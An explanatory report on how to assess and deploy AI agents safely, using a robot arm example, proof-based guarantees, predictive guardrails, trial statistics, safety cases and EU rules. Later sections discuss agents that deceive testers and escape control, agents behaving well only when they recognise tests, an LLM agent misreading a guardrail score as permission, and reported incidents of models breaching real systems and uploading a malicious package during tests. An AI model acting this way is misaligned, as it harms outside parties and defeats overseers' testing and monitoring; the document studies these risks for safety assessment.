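ARIA has since changed the plan twice. It first cancelled an £18 million strand that would have trained specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved to cybersecurity. Ammann, who now runs the programme, also writes that timely international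 agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in late 2026, teams are still building and testing an open-source toolkit for writing and checking proofs. More than twenty theory projects have worked on the languages for models and specifications, and some have finished. Eight new cybersecurity projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware, including systems that contain AI agents. The work closest to a physical application is on pharmaceutical supply chains, where a team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and is now developing products with industrial partners.

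This work is foundational, and the programme's page presents no AI agent that controls a physical system under a checked guarantee. An assessor therefore can't yet cite the programme as evidence that the approach works for robots.

### Can anyone write the model?

The usual objection to guaranteed safety is that a proof moves the problem somewhere else. It runs as follows:

- A proof applies to the real world only as far as the model and the specification do.
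- Open settings contain people, unfamiliar objects and other agents, and nobody can list everything they might do.
- A model detailed enough to be useful will therefore leave out something that matters, and one loose enough to include everything will allow no useful proof.

The specification has the same problem as the guardrails discussed earlier, because a requirement like "the agent does not mislead customers" lacks the exact meaning of one like "no application reads another's memory."

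Ammann accepts much of this. According to the thesis, trust will rest on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, and it includes funding for tools to help people write them and find their gaps. But a model doesn't need to be exact if it is broad enough to include the truth. If engineers don't know whether it takes 0.5 or 2 newtons to tip the glass, the model can allow the whole range, and the proof then has to hold even at 0.5. A monitor can also compare sensor readings with what the model allows, and hand over to a simple backup controller when the two don't match.

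Both measures have limitations. A broader model forces the arm to move more slowly, and if the model is too broad, no certificate exists. The monitor helps only if the mismatch appears while a safe action is still available. That might happen when a motor drifts slowly, but it would not when a glass is already falling.

For the arm, the reply is fairly good. The table is small, the relevant forces have known limits, and a separate sensor can watch the glass. For the agent that runs a company, the reply seems weak, because any range of customer behaviour broad enough to be true is too broad to prove anything about profit or harm. Proofs can still show that the agent can't take certain actions. For example, a proof that it can't pay out more than £10,000 without a second signature doesn't depend on a theory of customers, but the agent could still do a lot of damage below that limit.

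### A predictor without goals

When nobody can write the model by hand, a powerful AI might supply it, but that AI could have goals of its own and misreport the danger. To address this risk, Yoshua Bengio proposes Scientist AI, a system trained only to estimate how likely statements are to be true. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before the agent can install it, Scientist AI estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, to interrupt an essential service and to create a new weakness. Separate code then compares these estimates with fixed limits.

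*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out two main requirements for training the predictor. The first is to record most text as a claim that somebody made. The predictor then treats "a supplier wrote that the glass is unbreakable" as evidence to explain, and can still conclude that the glass will break. The second is never to reward a prediction for what happens after people act on it, because such rewards could teach the predictor to give answers that steer people.

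The guardrail blocks an action if it raises the predicted odds of harm too far above those of abstaining:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{act}}}{1-p_{\text{act}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{1-p_{\text{abstain}}} > \alpha$$

Suppose α is 2 and the glass has a 0.1% chance of spilling if the arm does nothing. A swing with a 2% chance of a spill scores 3.0, so the guardrail blocks it. A detour with a 0.3% chance scores 1.1, so the guardrail allows it. On this scale, an action that raises the chance of a spill from 10% to 20% scores only 0.8 and passes, although it adds far more risk than the blocked swing. An assessor would therefore want an absolute limit as well.

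Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They argue that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that nothing in training pushes it towards that pattern. If a disaster needed 20 underestimates, and each had an independent 10% chance of arising by accident, the combined chance would be 10⁻²⁰. The actual argument doesn't rely on independence, but it does assume that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't concentrate on them.

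A single underestimate of risk can be enough for an agent to spill a glass. The safety case explicitly excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, as well as deliberate misuse. It also measures safety against what the available evidence supports, so if the evidence contains no collisions, a predictor can satisfy the theorem and still be wrong about them. The proof therefore addresses deception by the predictor, and an assessor still needs the prediction tests described earlier to find errors caused by ignorance.

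A planner may also search for actions whose danger the predictor underestimates, just as planners exploit errors in any model. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) notes that the argument doesn't by itself cover larger agents built on top of the predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics can produce an agent with similar guarantees. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice or ready soon enough to matter.

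LawZero's case is so far theoretical. The paper specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero proposes experiments to test the assumptions. In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate the main components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

A good forecast can still lead to harm if the agent is left to interpret it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a language-model agent that was handling an appeal over a removed video. The agent asked a guardrail about its next step and received a risk score of zero, along with a standard instruction to propose a safer action. It took the zero to mean that it had met all the procedural conditions, which the guardrail had not checked, and went ahead with its original plan. This is a single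 case, but it supports having separate code enforce the limits and check the conditions, so that a low risk score never counts as permission. People may also try to deceive these checks, so their accuracy under ordinary conditions is an upper estimate of the protection they give.

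## Deciding whether to deploy

After these tests, an assessor has to decide whether the arm may carry real glasses near people. Each result covers one part of one version of the agent under one set of conditions, so the assessor has to work out what the results support together. The methods for this come from robotics and statistics. The claim that some agents can't be tested safely is based on argument and on incidents with language models.

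### Four levels of evidence

In their October 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues sort evidence into four levels. The entries for the arm below are invented.

| Level | What it measures | A good result for the arm | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the predictions are right | f predicts 98% of tipped glasses | The planner picks plans from the other 2% |
| Planning | Which plans the agent prefers, and what they would really cost | In a simulator, no chosen plan passes within 10 cm of the glass | The motors respond late |
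| Behaviour | What happens when the agent acts | No spills in 1,600 real deliveries | A worn gripper or a software update |
| Operation | Whether safety lasts through faults, interventions and updates | In six months, operators caught every fault in time | Conditions that those six months did not include |

A good result at one level doesn't guarantee one at the next. Suppose f and the planner are both right, and the plan keeps the gripper 10 cm from the glass. If the gripper moves at 50 cm per second and each command takes effect 0.2 seconds late, the delay alone can bring the gripper 10 cm closer, enough to hit the glass.

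Good behaviour doesn't prove that the model is accurate either. If a separate distance sensor stops the arm before every collision, the arm could make 1,600 clean deliveries even if f ignored glasses completely. The fault would show only once the sensor failed or somebody removed it.

Evidence from real operation can also be narrow. The survey describes an experiment in which a world model detected unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. It counts this as operational evidence of detection only, because detecting a fault doesn't show that the aircraft could recover in time.

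### Writing a complete claim

The survey's template for a claim has four fields: the operating assumptions and version, what the method changes, the measure and test conditions, and the deepest level at which anyone has shown an effect. Wang and colleagues mark a claim as incomplete if any field is empty.

"The safety filter makes the arm safe around glasses" fills in almost nothing. A complete version might read:

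The filter changes whether the arm tips a glass, as measured by the number of tipped glasses in 1,600 deliveries with random layouts. This result is for release 3 of the world model with 300 sampled plans per search, indoor lighting, one plastic glass on the table and nobody within reach. The tests demonstrated an effect on the arm's behaviour, but no effects beyond that.

This wording shows that the claim doesn't cover water, people or release 4. According to the survey, a strong claim should also state the planning horizon, any adversary and the remaining ways to fail.

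The template describes how much a method helps, but deciding whether to deploy also requires knowing how often the system still fails. If the filter cut the number of tipped glasses from 24 to 12, the claim would be complete and true, but the arm would still tip a glass about once in 133 deliveries.

### How many clean trials are enough

If the arm spills with probability p on each delivery, the chance of n deliveries without a spill is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

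$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper written mainly for surgeons, calls this the rule of three and credits it to the statistician Hanley.

The Veo study included about 1,600 real trials, a large number for robotics. If an arm completed that many deliveries without a spill, the assessor could say with 95% confidence that the true spill rate is at most about 0.19%. At 200 deliveries a day, a 0.19% rate would still mean two or three spills a week.

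| Highest acceptable rate | Clean trials needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 hours, or over a year without a break |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 100,000 hours, or over 11 years |

A single spill in the 1,600 trials would raise the limit to about 0.30%. The assessor should choose the acceptable rate and the number of trials in advance, to avoid the temptation to keep running trials until the figure looks good.

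The formula assumes that the trials are independent, have the same chance of failure and resemble real use, and that somebody notices every failure. Suppose the 1,600 trials consist of 16 table layouts with 100 deliveries each. If spills depend almost entirely on the layout, the assessor effectively has 16 trials, and the limit is about 17%.

An agent that keeps learning violates the first assumption. If engineers retrain the arm every night and it makes 100 deliveries a day, then after 16 days the 1,600 clean trials come from 16 different agents. The current one has at most 100, which gives a limit of 3%. Results from earlier versions still help if there is good reason to think little has changed, but that reason has to come from outside the formula. Retraining only on clean deliveries could make the arm worse, because f might become worse at predicting collisions.

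### Safety cases and staged release

Assessors cannot run three million trials on a robot arm, so they have to combine several kinds of evidence about rare harms. A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step.

For the arm, the argument might be that hitting a person's hand requires three failures. Suppose f wrongly predicts a clear path in 1 of 100 deliveries with a hand nearby, the learned filter misses 1 in 10 of those errors, and the distance sensor misses 1 hand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the arm hits a hand in one in a million such deliveries, and engineers can test each figure separately. But the filter also relies on f, so the two may fail together. If the filter misses 9 in 10 of f's errors, the rate rises to about 1 in 111,000. Most of the protection then comes from the sensor, so the assessor should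 test the sensor hardest.

The assumptions also have to stay true after deployment. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, describes a driverless car validated under certain conditions. If visibility drops, the car has to detect the change and work out how it affects safe driving, but Zou notes that world models usually don't represent such operating limits explicitly. The arm's safety case should therefore list its assumptions, such as "one glass on the table", with a check for each and a safe response if the check fails.

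Staged release limits the damage if the safety case is wrong. The arm could start with plastic glasses behind a barrier, move on to real glasses with an operator at the stop button, then serve one canteen at reduced speed. In the supervised stage, the assessor should count each operator stop as a failure unless a replay shows that nothing would have gone wrong. At a spill rate of 0.19%, ten arms making 200 deliveries a day each would spill about four glasses on the first day, and a thousand arms would spill about 375.

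### Updates and rollback

Wang and colleagues found that studies of world models under continual training measure whether the model still performs its earlier tasks. Good performance on those tasks doesn't show that previously safe behaviour is still safe. After an update, an assessor can compare the old and new versions' decisions on saved situations, then repeat the planner and objective tests, and then run new real trials on a few arms.

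Retraining can introduce errors into f if the logs pair outcomes with actions the arm never carried out. Suppose the planner proposes a fast swing, the safety filter replaces it with a retreat, and the glass stays upright. If the log pairs that outcome with the swing, f learns to predict that fast swings are harmless. Engineers should record both the proposed action and the one the arm carried out, and train f on the action carried out.

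If an update goes wrong, operators need to restore the previous version quickly. They should store the encoder, f, the cost function, the filter and all the settings together, because a filter trained on one encoder's latent states may give wrong results on another's. They should also practise switching back. Restoring the old version doesn't repair corrupted logs, so the next retraining could bring the fault back.

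These methods are harder to use for the agent that runs a company. Its owners could start with a spending limit of £100 and raise it gradually, but restoring last month's version of the agent wouldn't cancel a contract it had signed since. They would also be assuming that an agent that behaves well with £100 will behave well with £1 million.

### Agents that may be impossible to test safely

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024) reject that assumption for very capable agents. They discuss long-term planning agents, which favor the plans they expect to best serve a goal over a long period. They argue that such an agent may have reason to deceive people and escape their control, for example if people could withhold its reward.

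A tester wants to know whether the agent would escape if it could. A dangerous agent may escape during the test if it has a real chance to, but a capable agent may realise when it has no such chance and behave well whatever its aims.

The tester could instead try a convincing fake. In a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy Podcast, Cohen agreed that this should work for agents that believe the fake. But it would stop working as soon as an agent recognized it as fake, and the tester could not predict this from years of good results with weaker agents.

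A pass is weak evidence of safety if dangerous agents can recognise the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of candidate agents would escape if they could, and that 95% of those recognise the test and behave well. If every safe agent passes, about 9.5% of the agents that pass are still dangerous. Repeating the test doesn't help if the same agents recognise it each time, and the rule of three doesn't apply, because agents fail at a different rate in tests than in use.

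Cohen and colleagues propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. In an interview, Cohen suggested listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape control and estimating the training resources that could produce them. Systems that only imitate people would be exempt, and governments could relax the ban once researchers knew how to verify that an agent was safe. Treaties or limits on hardware exports could extend the ban to other countries.

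One objection is that the ban would also block harmless agents. Cohen accepts this and expects that some long-term planning agents would be "magnificent", but says nobody yet knows how to make them. Cohen also reports that many academics dismiss the argument as speculation without saying which step is wrong. Some critics do identify a step, including Turner, who argues that training need not produce an agent whose goal is reward. If so, the incentive to escape and the need for a ban are both less certain.

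Testers may also be able to examine an agent's plans as well as its behavior. An explicit planner can score plans without carrying them out, so testers could give it a latent state representing a situation in which nobody is watching and see which plan it prefers. They would then not have to choose between a harmless test and a dangerous one. But they would need to be able to construct such a state, and the agent would have to be unable to tell it from a real one. Nobody has shown that this works for an agent as capable as the ones Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

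*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task proves that an agent has at least that much ability, but that risks from agents with the wrong aims may be impossible to evaluate. On this view, a test can give good reason to reject an agent but can't show that a very capable one is safe.

The assessor can still test the arm, which cannot detect a test and gains nothing by passing one.

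### Models that reached real systems during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its language models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed its own models' break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic found three of the incidents in that review but missed the fourth.

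In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers later restarted the model from points in the record and added stronger signs that the systems were real. The model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

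The incidents support part of the untestability argument, because the tests themselves caused the damage and Anthropic's earlier checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it relied on the model's written reasoning and wrongly concluded that nothing was real.

But these models did not behave like the agent Cohen and colleagues describe. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no aim beyond the assigned task. They also behaved badly while saying they were in a test, whereas Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns agents that behave well because they recognise a test. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, two newer models still took harmful actions, though less often, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might be more careful with real systems, so a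 test could overstate the danger as well as understate it. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply outside the simulation.

A practical lesson is to keep more than one barrier between a test and the real world. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It wouldn't have prevented a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

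### Limits on computation or on autonomous operation

A ban on "sufficiently capable" agents needs a way to identify them. The usual proxy is the amount of computation used in training, which Cohen calls crude. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as high-impact unless its developer shows otherwise. Osogami (2025) estimates in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B used about 4 × 10²⁵, so the threshold covers large language models and agents built on them.

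The threshold on training computation would not cover the planners described earlier. A graphics card that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the most a current one can do, would reach about 2 × 10¹⁹ in five hours. Training LeWorldModel on one card for a few hours therefore falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 500,000. This doesn't matter for a planner that pushes blocks. The larger problem is that a planner can become more capable by searching longer, and increasing its search from 9,000 rollouts to 900,000 doesn't change the training computation.

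Osogami makes the same point about agents that reason at run time, but doesn't think limiting run-time computation would solve the problem. Several people can run the same agent in parallel, one run can reuse another's results, and training is hard to separate from use when an agent keeps learning. Osogami instead proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, regulators would allow sequences of T actions only once they know that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk.

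This limits what an agent can do before someone checks on it, whatever its aims are. But it assumes that people can rule out harmful single actions in advance, and a single movement can spill a glass. The result also depends on what counts as an action, because one of HWM's macro-actions contains many ordinary movements. An agent with hidden aims could behave well through every short sequence and wait for a longer one. Osogami recognises this kind of danger in tests, where an agent might act harmlessly until a date when it expects to be in use.

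### EU rules in late 2026

EU law doesn't forbid building long-term planning agents. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, and long-term planning isn't among them. For general-purpose models above the threshold, the Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold, and may consider the model's autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether to do so.

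Other duties depend on what a system is for. If the company agent screened job applicants or decided who gets a loan, it would probably count as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for such uses apply from December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products apply from August 2028.

The arm would fall under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 (Hansato, *EU Machinery Regulation 2027*, 2026). The regulation requires an outside body to assess some machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. This requirement could cover a learned safety filter but not a learned planner behind an ordinary distance sensor, which gives manufacturers another reason to keep the safety function separate from the planner.

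The AI Act would also have applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery, but the EU changed this in 2026. The requirements will now come through the Machinery Regulation, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) says they must cover risk management, training data, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the Commission has until August 2028 to write these requirements. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker and keeps no record showing why. Manufacturers can use AI Act standards in the meantime, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. Eurogip, a French organisation, points out that the general health and safety requirements for machinery still apply in full.

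Driverless cars have their own approval rules, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to them directly. Under a 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, authorities audit how the manufacturer manages safety, check whether its simulations are credible, and test the vehicle on tracks and roads. The manufacturer must also report safety problems after the vehicle enters service, which gives regulators evidence from actual use as well as from tests.
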